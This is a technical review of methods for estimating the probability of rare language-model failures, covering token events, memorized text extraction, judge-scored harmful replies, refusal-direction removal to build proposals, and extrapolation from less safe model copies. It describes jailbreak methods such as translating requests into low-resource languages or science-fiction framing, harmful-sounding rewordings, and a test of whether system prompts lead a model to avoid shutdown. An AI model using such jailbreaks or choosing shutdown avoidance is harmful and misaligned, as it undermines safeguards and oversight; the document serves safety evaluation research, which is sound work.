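The token "ThumbnailImage" is harmless. ARC concedes that if developers did fear a particular token, they could easily block it with a filter. Removing the token from the options at every step makes its probability exactly zero, leaving nothing to estimate. The argument for estimating catastrophes assumed that checking every output would take too many resources, but checking for one token takes almost none.

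Such a filter would not prevent much harm either, because the event is defined as producing one vocabulary entry, rather than a word or a meaning. A model can usually build the same word from smaller tokens or choose a synonym, and neither counts as the event.

A filter can't handle cases where the same token is right for some inputs and wrong for others. For example, if a program asks a model whether to approve a payment and reads only "yes" or "no", both tokens have to stay available. A "yes" is a single-token failure only when the model should have refused the payment, so measuring wrong approvals with a rule that looks only at the output would require restricting D to payments the model should refuse.

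ARC expects the behaviour people worry about to involve long generated text or action in the outside world, such as forming and carrying out a plan, rather than a single token. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* draws the same contrast and studies sampled answers of many tokens to realistic prompts written to provoke failures.

Single-token events isolate the estimation problem. A rule can detect the token without error, so when an estimate disagrees with a precise reference value, the estimation method must be at fault. Much of the difficulty of estimation remains, because the token can appear at many positions and after a huge number of different beginnings. Yang and colleagues consider constructing events that are simultaneously realistic, rare and verifiable to be a separate research topic, and for now they give up some realism.

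In one comparison, they ran the sampling method of Dorman and colleagues, which repeatedly cuts a continuation at a random point and regenerates the rest, on five Token Presence targets. For the two most common, with probabilities of 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, its estimates were within a factor of two of the reference. For the other three, the rarest of which had a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, it found no hits and returned zero. They warn that such runs can miss an event entirely and still pass a standard check for convergence, so without the reference values the zeros might have seemed reassuring. Their own method, which retrains a copy of the model to favour the target, came within a factor of two on all five. They did not tune Dorman and colleagues' method for individual targets, so it might do better with tuning.

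I find the reply more convincing for failures than for successes.

A method that fails on a single token is unlikely to do better on an event spread over a whole paragraph. But a single token gives a method information that most events don't, because the model computes the target's logit and probability on every run, even when the target is very unlikely to appear. When the event is an answer that explains how to make a poison, the model computes no single number that shows how close it came to giving that answer. Yang and colleagues use the target token's logit and probability to train their method, and they say they chose informative signals on purpose.

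## What is measured when the event is a string of several tokens?

A language model computes a probability for any particular answer written out in full, but not for a description such as "an answer that explains how to make a poison". For a fixed prompt, the answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Running the model once over the prompt and answer together gives all of these probabilities, which researchers call teacher forcing. This involves no sampling, so a probability of 10⁻²⁷ takes no more computation than one of 10⁻³.

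A single string under a single prompt therefore poses no rare-event problem. The problem arises when the prompts vary, because a few unusual prompts may account for nearly all of the string's average probability, and a modest sample of prompts will miss them. It also arises when many different strings count as the event.

Suppose an answer has twenty tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.5. The answer's probability is 0.5²⁰, or about 10⁻⁶. If 99 other wordings give the same information and are equally likely, the probability that the model gives the information in one of the 100 wordings is about 10⁻⁴. Measuring only the original wording gives the exact probability of that string but underestimates the probability of the harm by a factor of 100. Adding up 100 probabilities is easy, but listing the wordings may not be, because a text with thirty places where either of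 two phrases would do has more than a billion versions.

The length of a string also has a large effect on its probability. At an average probability of 0.87 per token, a string of 50 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻³, and one of 200 tokens about 10⁻¹². So a long answer can have a tiny probability even when the model assigns a fairly high probability to every token.

The product of the tokens' conditional probabilities is the probability that the output begins with the string. If the output must also end there, the product must also include the probability of the end-of-text token. If the string may appear anywhere in a longer output, one forward pass is not enough, because many texts could come before it.

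### Spellings and sampling settings

The same text can correspond to several strings of tokens. A model might produce "unsafe" as one token, as "un" and "safe", or as "uns" and "afe". A six-letter word has 32 such splits if the vocabulary contains all the pieces. The tokeniser always picks the same one, called the canonical tokenisation, and teacher forcing normally scores only that one. But as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out, models also give every other split a nonzero probability, though typically a small one.

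The probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenisations. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing this sum is #P-hard, which means an efficient exact method almost certainly doesn't exist. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated the sum by importance sampling. In most cases, counting only the default tokenisation changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5%, but the difference was larger for text with long, complex words.

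A 0.5% gap in the log probability makes the true probability about 7% higher for a string at 10⁻⁶ and about 36% higher for one at 10⁻²⁷. Both corrections are small compared with the factor of a hundred from rewording. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) likewise calls the canonical tokenisation a reasonable approximation, because models are trained on canonically tokenised text.

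Sampling settings can matter much more. Suppose that at each of three steps the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the string contains the less likely token every time. At temperature 1, the string's probability is 10⁻³. A temperature of 0.5 squares the token probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which turns 0.1 into about 0.012 and lowers the string's probability to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. Top-k sampling, another common setting, keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step. With k = 40, a string has zero probability if any of its tokens ranks below 40th at its step. The strings that remain possible become more likely. If the top forty tokens hold 95% of the probability at every step, the probability of a twenty-token string rises by a factor of nearly three.

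### When the exact words are the harm

A model that recites a page of a copyrighted novel, or someone's address from its training data, does harm by producing that particular text. Researchers usually test for this by giving the model a passage from a training document and checking whether it reproduces the words that follow in the document.

In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) computed the probability of the true continuation under top-k sampling with k = 40. In one example from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B continues a passage word for word with probability 0.1431, or about one time in seven. Greedy decoding produces slightly different text, so a test that checks its output for an exact match would record no reproduction.

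Even here, the exact string is too narrow an event, because a publisher would hardly accept a changed comma as a defence against a claim of copying. When Cooper and colleagues also counted continuations that differ from the original by at most five token insertions, deletions or replacements, the probability in the *Gatsby* example rose to at least 0.716, five times the exact figure. In another case, with the larger Llama 2 70B, the near matches had a total probability of 0.777 while the exact text was below 0.001, a gap due to a space after a dash.

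There are too many near matches to add up their probabilities individually. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10¹² strings differ from a given 50-token string by at most two replacements. Sampling would work, but reliably estimating a probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000 continuations per passage.

The researchers instead used beam search, which builds up the most likely continuations one token at a time. At each step the program extends 20 partial continuations with each of their 40 most likely next tokens, then keeps the best 20 of the resulting 800. After the last step it keeps all 800 and adds the exact probabilities of those that are close enough to the original. The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the event's probability, and computing it takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples. In one test where the true probability was near 0.01, the total was 89.4%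 of an estimate from 10,000 samples.

This works because memorised text is concentrated in a few very likely strings. A 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.001 can contain at most nine tokens that aren't the model's top choice, since each such token has a probability of 0.5 or less. But beam search could miss nearly all of a harm that is spread over thousands of wordings, each with a probability of 10⁻⁶.

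A match also doesn't prove that the model memorised the text, because some continuations are easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, compared Wikipedia passages from a model's training data with passages from entries written after its training ended. With greedy decoding, OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, which it could not have memorised. With fifty tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. A ten-token match is therefore a poor definition of the event if the intended event is reproduction from memory.

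To set a threshold for each whole book, Cooper and colleagues paired it with a newer book by the same author. They removed the newer book's quotations from older works, then set the threshold at the highest probability of any remaining 50-token passage. For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, probabilities so small that only an exact calculation could measure them. Passages above the threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

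Most of those passages would never appear in use. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing once. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The passages that the model would reproduce exactly within 100,000 attempts, with at least 95% probability, covered 12.3% of the book, or 18.7% with near matches. A court might care about what the model has stored, but an estimate of how often users will receive copied text should use these smaller figures.

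### A fixed sentence as a stand-in for harm

The exact wording of dangerous instructions doesn't matter, but Jones and colleagues used exact strings for much of their forecasting work because they needed elicitation probabilities for a very large number of queries.

The researchers chose ten chemical and nine biological substances and wrote one sentence of harmful information for each. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned only to be helpful then wrote 100,000 queries per substance, meant to draw out the information without mentioning it. The researchers discarded queries that contained the sentence's keyword. They used the elicitation probabilities of 100 to 1,000 queries to try to predict what would happen with tens of thousands.

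Their method assumes a regular pattern among the most dangerous queries. For a query with elicitation probability p, define a score

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ should fall along a straight line, aψ + b with a negative. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it. In practice, this means that the exponent of the worst query's probability shrinks by a constant factor for each tenfold increase in queries. If the top 1% of queries starts at 10⁻⁸ and the top 0.1% at 10⁻⁶, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the top 0.01% should start at 10⁻⁴·⁵ and the top 0.001% at about 10⁻³·⁴.

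The experiments used different events. The errors below are average distances between the forecast and the actual value, in orders of magnitude. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ones.

| Quantity forecast | Event | Error | Error of simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any one query | Fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
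| Share of queries above a probability threshold | Keyword, after the start of the sentence | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence | Fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability for any one query | Keyword anywhere in a sampled answer | 0.17 | not reported |
| Highest probability for any one system prompt | Misaligned choice in a two-option question | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The last row comes from a separate experiment with 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model. The experiment tested whether any of these prompts would lead the model to choose an option such as avoiding shutdown.

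An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. But 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The error for sampled answers is small partly because their measured probabilities span a narrower range. Jones and colleagues drew 100 answers for most queries, so the smallest nonzero probability they could record was usually 1%, whereas the probability of a whole sentence can be many orders of magnitude lower.

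Angell and colleagues object that the fixed sentence is a handcrafted proxy for the risk of a query, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it misses equally useful rewordings. If the chosen sentence is harmful, its probability is a lower bound on the probability of harm. A high value is therefore a warning, but the probability of harm can also be high when the value is low.

There is little reason to expect the gap to be the same for every query and every model, and it may matter more if it varies. Suppose an update makes a model open 99.9% of its answers with a friendly greeting. The probability that an answer begins with the chosen sentence could fall a thousandfold, even though users receive the same information.

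The best argument for the proxy is that it takes little compute. Scoring 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances takes 1.9 million passes through a model. Angell and colleagues, who use a judge instead, drew 1,000 answers per query even with importance sampling, which would mean 1.9 billion answers for the same queries. As with single tokens, exact values also let researchers trace errors to the method, or here to chance in which queries were drawn. And when Jones and colleagues switched to sampled answers, many of the substances, though not all, still followed the straight line. These points support using fixed sentences to develop and test a forecasting method, but not reading the forecasts as rates of harm.

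### Several tokens, in order or in any order

An event covers more wordings if it requires only certain tokens and leaves the rest of the text free. Yang and colleagues defined a Token Presence event, in which one target token must appear, and extended it to several tokens in two ways. An ordered event occurs if all the target tokens appear in a given order, with any number of other tokens between them. A conjunctive event occurs if they all appear in any order.

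After the prompt "Once upon a time", GPT-2 Small might continue with ", the village was fooling itself." This contains "the", "was" and "village", so it satisfies the conjunctive event for those three tokens, but not the ordered event "the", then "was", then "village". In continuations of ten tokens, the conjunctive event has a probability of 8.06 × 10⁻⁵. The ordered event has a probability of 5.75 × 10⁻⁶, about a fourteenth as large.

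Reference probabilities are harder to obtain for these events than for a single token, where every sampled continuation contributes to the estimate. With an ordered list of m targets v₁, …, vₘ, the corresponding estimator is

P[event] = E[ Σ p(vₘ | y₍<ℓ₎) · 1(v₁, …, vₘ₋₁ have appeared in order, but not yet all m) ],

where the sum runs over the positions ℓ as before. A continuation contributes nothing until all the targets but the last have appeared, and in most continuations they never do. For a conjunctive event, a position counts only when exactly one target is still missing, whichever it is.

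The rarest ordered event in the study is "the", then "was", then "connect". Its reference probability, estimated from 512,000 continuations, is 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, with a relative standard error of 7.16%. For the rarest conjunctive event, the same three tokens in any order, the error is 9.17%. These errors are roughly ten times the error for "ThumbnailImage", a single token at least 300 times rarer, although that estimate used twice as many continuations. They are still far smaller than the error from counting occurrences, because the ordered event would appear less than once on average in 512,000 continuations.

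Yang and colleagues then tested Iterative Unalignment, their method of training a proposal, on these events. For ordered events, the guidance signal rewards the next target token still missing from the continuation. For conjunctive events, it rewards all the targets throughout. For the rarest and the most common event of each kind, the table shows how many samples each method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference.

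| Event | Reference probability | Naive sampling | Trained proposal | Reduction in samples | Gain after all computing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", then "was", then "connect" | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090× | 35.3× |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 804,821 | 4,096 | 196× | 11.3× |
| "the", then "was", then "and" | 2.59 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 12× | 0.017× |
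| "the", "was", "and" in any order | 6.57 × 10⁻³ | 455 | 256 | 1.8× | 0.007× |

Training the proposal takes far more compute than drawing a few thousand samples, so the method saves compute only for rare events. For the most common ordered event, it used about 59 times as much compute as naive sampling.

The reduction for the rarest ordered event is more than ten times that for the rarest conjunctive one. This is partly because the ordered event is three times rarer, so naive sampling needs more samples to estimate it. But the conjunctive event also needed 3.6 times as many samples from the trained proposal. Its three tokens can appear in six orders, and the proposal has to cover them all. This difficulty is likely to be worse for a harmful answer that can be worded in thousands of ways. However, the evidence is limited to five events of each kind, all tested on GPT-2 Small with ten-token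 continuations.

Some real failures consist of steps in a particular order, such as an agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting a database. Failures in ordinary language are harder to define by token order, because a warning can contain the same words in the same order as a recommendation. Angell and colleagues contrast token-order events, whose probabilities Boyd and colleagues had earlier estimated by importance sampling, with traits such as harmfulness, which one can determine only after reading the whole response.

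## What is measured when a classifier or judge decides?

A judge is a classifier or language model that labels whether an output counts as the failure. With a judge, the event is the set of outputs it flags, in any wording it can recognise. This removes the need for a list of strings, which could not cover every way of explaining how to make a poison.

A judge can also read the request, so it can tell a wrongly approved payment from a correctly approved one even if the model's output is "yes" both times. Angell and colleagues write their judge as h(x; c), where x is the reply and c is the request. They use it for traits such as sycophancy, which depend on how a reply relates to what the user said.

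The drawback is that we can only find out whether an output belongs to the event by running the judge on it, and two judges of the same harm can define very different events. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight jailbreak methods on three models. One method translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A keyword rule, which counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, gave this method 144 successes in 150 cases, the most of the eight. A language model that rated how specific and convincing the replies were gave it 4, the fewest. Many replies from one of the three tested models merely translated the request back into English.

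The keyword rule is precisely defined but matches the harm poorly. Also, one judge is not always stricter than another. For a method that hides requests in science fiction, a trained classifier labeled none of 150 cases a success, while the language model labeled 56 as successes.

### What has to stay fixed

Wu and Hilton suggested the event "writes buggy code", which occurs if GPT-4 reasons about the code and ends its reply with YES. Defining this event precisely requires several more choices.

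Several model versions are called "GPT-4", and they may flag different programs. A model's verdict can also depend on how the question is worded. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, using two prompts with the same meaning. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in a quarter of the cases tested.

The definition also needs a rule for extracting the verdict from the judge's reply. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) could not extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies in a pilot study, and later required the judges to answer in a fixed format. If the event is rare, its estimated probability could depend more on whether unreadable verdicts count as failures than on what the model under test does.

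The verdict also depends on the decoding settings and, for a judge that gives a score, on the threshold. Even at temperature 0, a judge on a commercial service may give different verdicts on the same input. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature 0, with the model version unchanged. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A likely cause is that the service processes many customers' requests together, which slightly changes the arithmetic, though Ayyagari did not test this. The judges were comparing two answers, so the rates may differ for judgements of harm.

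A hosted judge can also become unavailable. During Ayyagari's study, the platform withdrew an older Gemini model before it could be compared with its successor as planned. If an event is defined by a model that is no longer available, nobody can check whether a new output belongs to the event. A judge with downloadable weights avoids this problem, and an ordinary program also avoids most of the other problems.

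### A verdict that changes from run to run

Suppose the judge still answers at random to some degree. For each output y, let h(y) be the probability that the judge flags it. A single sampled verdict is then a coin toss with probability h(y), and the chance that a random output gets flagged is

P[flagged] = E[h(y)], with y drawn from the model.

This is a well-defined number that researchers can estimate, but it is not the probability of any set of outputs. Each output counts as a failure to the degree h(y), much as a partly failed structure does in fuzzy reliability analysis. The alternative is to count an output as a failure only if the judge would flag it more than half the time, which makes the event a definite set of outputs again. The two rules can give quite different answers, as in this invented example.

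| Kind of output | Share of outputs | h(y) | Contribution to the average | Contribution under the majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Borderline | 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| Harmless | nearly all | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| Total | | | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |

The average is six times as large, and only a sixth of it comes from outputs that are clearly harmful. Two models with the same average could therefore pose very different risks. A fractional verdict is more informative if researchers also report how h(y) is distributed among the flagged outputs.

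If the judge answers with a single token, one pass gives h(y) as the probability of YES. Using this probability instead of a sampled verdict removes sampling noise without changing the expected result. If the judge reasons first, as in Wu and Hilton's example, h(y) depends on all the reasoning it might have produced, so one has to estimate it by running the judge repeatedly. Yagubyan found that it took 11 runs on average for the majority verdict to match that of 50 runs with 95% probability. This was a hard test because Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality.

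Importance sampling works unchanged with fractional verdicts. Each draw counts as its weight times h(y), and the formula Angell and colleagues give for the ideal proposal requires only that h is not negative. Multilevel splitting is more vulnerable to a random judge. It copies the samples with the highest scores, so it will favour outputs that scored high by chance, which may fall below the threshold when the judge scores them again.

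### Ten thousand replies to each request

Angell and colleagues' study, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, is the fullest test so far of rare-event estimation in which a judge decides whether the event occurred. It uses 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark with two judges of its own. One is a detailed prompt for a large language model. The other, according to *TamperBench* (2026), is a small Gemma model trained to reproduce the scores from that prompt. Angell and colleagues used the small model, which scores each reply 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counted a reply as harmful if it scored at least 0.75.

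They tested five models, with no jailbreaks. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

| Model | Greedy decoding | 10,000 replies at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' ranking depends on the number of replies per request. With few replies, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 replies it gave harmful answers to more requests.

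The 74.0% is roughly the share of requests whose probability of a harmful reply is above 10⁻⁴, because a request at that level has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful reply in 10,000 draws. It is not the probability that a reply is harmful. It is also sensitive to false alarms, since one wrongly flagged reply in 10,000 is enough to count a request.

Counting this way required more than 15 million judged replies across the five models. To reduce that number, Angell and colleagues built a proposal from each model by partly removing a direction associated with refusing from its internal activations while it wrote. They found this direction by taking the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They could also mix the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. Both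 adjustments keep the proposal close to the original model, which prevents extreme importance weights.

To choose the settings, they ran the judge on replies to a tenth of the requests. They then selected the proposal most likely to produce the flagged replies, weighting each reply by its probability under the original model. This tunes the proposal to the judge's verdicts, including any mistakes.

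Most of the estimates made with 1,000 replies per request agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies, though the estimates from ordinary replies are noisy for the rarest events. The researchers report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that it estimated probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 replies, where ordinary sampling would usually produce no hits.

For sycophancy and hallucination, the researchers used a different judge, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They tested each trait with 20 ordinary but leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an animal that doesn't exist. The judge scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and separately for coherence, and a reply counted as showing the trait only if both scores were at least 50. The coherence condition stops garbled text from counting as a hallucination,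 which is useful when the proposal disturbs the model's activations. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and helped more with sycophancy, the rarer trait.

Because these estimates take less computation, Angell and colleagues could study how much the wording of a request matters. They had the model Grok-3 write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷, and one rewording raised it to 0.19. Direct sampling supports the general pattern. With 100 replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of 100 original requests, and to 61% with the worst rewording of each.

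They then used the estimates to forecast the worst of n new requests. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose probability of a harmful reply is at most τ, the chance that at least one new request exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

The researchers estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and predicted the rest well. They say they split the rewordings at random, so many of the "unseen" requests were probably variants of requests already in the first group. Forecasting for requests on new subjects would be a harder test.

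All five models are small and answer without a separate reasoning stage. For reasoning models, the researchers propose showing the judge either the final answer alone or the whole output. This choice also changes the event being measured, because a model might work out a dangerous procedure in its reasoning and then decline to give it in its final answer.

### Why 0.75 and not 0.5?

A StrongREJECT score of 0.75 represents a grade, not a 75% chance that the reply is harmful. The small judge is prompted to give a grade from 1 to 5, and the five possible scores correspond to those grades. Grade 1 is for a reply that refuses or fails to help, and grade 5 is for one that gives all the help possible. The prompt describes grades 2 to 4 together, as partial help that may be vague, incomplete or wrong. The cut-off at 0.75 separates grade 3 from grade 4, but the prompt gives no criteria for telling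 them apart.

Angell and colleagues state this cut-off without arguing for it, and other researchers choose differently. Nguyen and colleagues require a score above 0.5. On a five-value scale that is the same rule, since no score lies between 0.5 and 0.75. But they used a version of the longer StrongREJECT prompt, whose score is

z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are grades from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the reply is. This formula gives nine possible values. A reply with grades of 4 and 3 scores 0.625, so it counts as harmful above 0.5 but not at 0.75.

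*ICON* (2026), a study of jailbreaks spread over several messages, uses a cut-off of 0.25, which earlier work chose because it agreed best with human experts. This cut-off is better justified than the other two, but probably not for rare events, because the best cut-off depends on how common harm is among the replies used to choose it. When nearly every reply is harmless, a lenient cut-off admits more false alarms for each true case, so a stricter one is likely to agree better with the experts. Someone who wants to count only seriously useful instructions has another reason to prefer 0.75, because vague half-answers may be much more common than complete ones and could dominate the estimate with a lower cut-off.

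Liu and colleagues measured how much the threshold can affect the estimated target, using a toxicity classifier on stories written by a small model. For one story opening, lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 on the classifier's own scale raised the reference probability from 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of 6.6. They also reused samples from two proposals tuned to the higher threshold, one of them built with Angell and colleagues' method, and both estimates for the lower threshold were less than half the reference. Three of the four versions of Liu and colleagues' own method, which samples from the original model, came within about 2% of the reference. When the threshold is uncertain, it is therefore safer to save the scores as well as the verdicts, and to be cautious about reusing a proposal.

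The number of possible scores also limits how many levels multilevel splitting can use. A five-value scale allows at most three levels to reach 0.75, whereas subset simulation used six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, to reach a probability of one in a million.

Even those three may be of little use. Suppose only two in 100,000 of a model's replies score above 0, and half of those reach 0.75. The event has probability 10⁻⁵, but nearly all of the difficulty is in getting from 0 to 0.25. A program that tries to keep the best tenth of its samples would usually have no basis for choosing between them, because they would all score 0.

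### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Another approach needs only the yes-or-no verdict, but requires a second model in which the failure is common. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri used Qwen 3 4B and a copy whose tendency to refuse someone had removed. At each token they blend the two models' logits,

logits(α) = α · (original) + (1 − α) · (altered copy),

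and sample from the blend. At α = 1 this is the original model and at α = 0 the altered copy. They found that the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly along a straight line in α wherever the rate is below 50%. So they measure it where failures are common and extend the line to α = 1. If the rate were 32% at α = 0.4, 10% at 0.5 and 3.2% at 0.6, the line would reach about 3 × 10⁻⁴ at α = 1.

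The saving of up to 30 times refers to a classification task. The researchers took HarmBench requests that produced no failure in 100 replies and tried to identify those that would produce at least one in 100,000. Extrapolation did this as well as naive sampling with up to 30 times as many replies. This shows that extrapolation ranks requests well, but not that its probabilities are correct. Extrapolation also beat importance sampling, but the version tested used the altered copy itself as the proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used. The researchers' judge, GPT-5.4-mini with StrongREJECT's instructions for recognising refusals, may also count vague answers as failures when they would score below 0.75.

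The method should work for any pass-or-fail check, including a whole test in which an automated attacker talks to the model over several turns. But the straight line was observed in the cases tested, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold in others.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested a related method against measured probabilities. They compared versions of Qwen3-8B from before and after training that made insecure code rarer, and pushed the logits in the opposite direction to that training until failures became common. Their judges were programs that inspected or ran the code, so the event was clearly defined. In one example, the model had to write code that compares two secret tokens without its running time depending on their values, and a parser flagged any ordinary equality test.

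They need only one batch of judged outputs, because the failures in it also provide the slope of the line. If H is the set of failures and p(y; α) the probability of output y at setting α, then

d log P[H] / dα = the average of d log p(y; α) / dα over the sampled failures.

The two models' token probabilities give the right-hand side directly. The identity holds only if H is the same set at every α, so a judge that became stricter or more lenient with the altered model's style would bias the slope.

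With 1,024 judged outputs per batch, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count, for probabilities down to a few in 100,000. This is good evidence for the method, but only for short pieces of code from one model.

Some of the largest errors came from whole functions that could fail in several ways. In one case, the altered model's batch contained none of the failing programs found in the direct count. Importance sampling on that batch gave about 1% of the measured probability, while extrapolation was only 31% too high. In another case, the batch again contained few of the relevant failures, and extrapolation gave an eighth of the measured probability. An event that covers every form of a failure is harder to estimate because the altered model may almost never produce some of those forms.

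Yang and colleagues point out a similar difficulty with the judge. A learned score defines an event exactly only if its threshold separates failures from all other relevant outputs. If failures have a probability of one in a million, collecting even 100 real ones to train or check such a judge would take about 100 million ordinary outputs. Developers can get examples more easily from an altered model, but a judge trained on those may not recognise the failures that only the original model produces.

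## Can a language model event be given a score for near misses?

A yes-or-no rule returns 0 for every output outside the event, however close it came. A score for near misses would have to rank those outputs. Most search methods also need a ranking of unfinished text to allocate computation early. Yang and colleagues, who introduced Iterative Unalignment in September 2026, consider three ways to produce such a score for events like an agent deleting important data, and find a basic problem with each.

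### Three candidate scores

The simplest candidate score is the event rule itself, with a value of 1 or 0. It fits the form of a limit-state function, but subset simulation could not use it to choose which misses to keep, because every miss would have the same score.

A much better candidate is the probability g that the event will still occur, given the text so far. For a finished output, g is 1 or 0. For an unfinished one, it is an average over the possible next tokens,

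g(text) = Σ p(u | text) · g(text followed by u),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. In the earlier three-token toy model, the target v has probability 0.002 after an A and 0.010 after a B. If the first token is an A, g is then 0.0080, and if it is a B, g is 0.0159. Neither text contains the target yet, but the one starting with B is twice as promising. Anyone who had g could even build the ideal proposal, by multiplying each token's probability by the value of g after that token and dividing by the value before it. In the toy model, 61% of the proposal's outputs would start with B, and every output would contain the target.

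But before the first token, g is the probability of the event, 0.01295 in the toy model, so computing g means solving the original problem. An exact calculation has to follow every possible continuation, which is infeasible even for ten tokens from GPT-2 Small.

One could instead train a second model to predict g from sampled outputs, but this faces the same shortage of examples as training a judge. Once ordinary sampling has produced 100 failures, counting them is enough to estimate the probability to within about 10%.

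The objection to learned scores is weaker when the score only has to be roughly right, because even a crude score learned from a less safe copy of the model may help guide a search. The objection mainly rules out using a single learned score both to define the event exactly and to guide the search.

### A fixed event with a separate signal

Yang and colleagues therefore define the event only by the yes-or-no rule and use a separate guidance signal to build the proposal. The program still applies the rule to every sampled output and reweights those that satisfy it, so a poor signal can't change which outputs count. It can only make the estimate less precise, as long as the proposal can still produce every output in the event.

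The signal has to vary among outputs that fall short of the event, and raising it should make the event more common. It should also be high for every output in the event, though it may be high for harmless outputs too. One example is an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A signal that rewards the delete command alone is also high for attempts that fail because the agent lacks permission. The rule counts those attempts as 0, so they only waste samples.

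Missing part of the event is much worse. Suppose an agent deletes the data with probability 10⁻⁶, and half of the deletions happen through a shell command and half through a database query. With a broad signal, the proposal might produce a deletion on 10% of draws, split evenly between the two routes. Each deletion then has a weight of 10⁻⁵, and 1,000 draws estimate the probability with a relative error of about 10%.

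A signal that rewards only the shell command might lead to a proposal that produces the event in half its draws but leaves the query at its original probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Nearly every run of 1,000 draws would contain about 500 hits and give an estimate close to 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value. About one run in 2,000 would include a query, with a weight of 1, and give an estimate of 10⁻³, a thousand times too high. The estimate is correct on average over all runs, but someone who does only one run will probably get a wrong answer despite seeing hundreds of consistent hits.

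Iterative Unalignment builds its proposal by retraining a copy of the model. At each of 300 steps, the program samples 128 continuations from the current copy and adjusts a small set of added weights to increase the average of

S(y) − λR(y).

S is the guidance signal. For Token Presence, it is the average log-probability of the target token over all positions. R is a penalty for moving the copy's next-token probabilities away from the original's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence and summed over positions. If λ is too small, the copy produces the event in only a few ways, and if λ is too large, the event stays rare. The program therefore raises λ when the importance weights become too uneven and lowers it when they are more even than necessary. After training, it freezes the copy and draws new samples for the estimate.

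If the signal does not cover part of the event, the penalty cannot restore that part. The observed weights can't show that the part is missing either, because they come only from outputs that the copy produced.

On Token Presence, the reduction in the number of samples needed was very large. Each row of the table gives the geometric mean of the sample counts for ten targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. As with the multi-token events, 95% of estimates must fall within a factor of ten of the reference.

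| Model | Tokens generated | Naive sampling | Trained proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10 | 87,300,000 | 349 |
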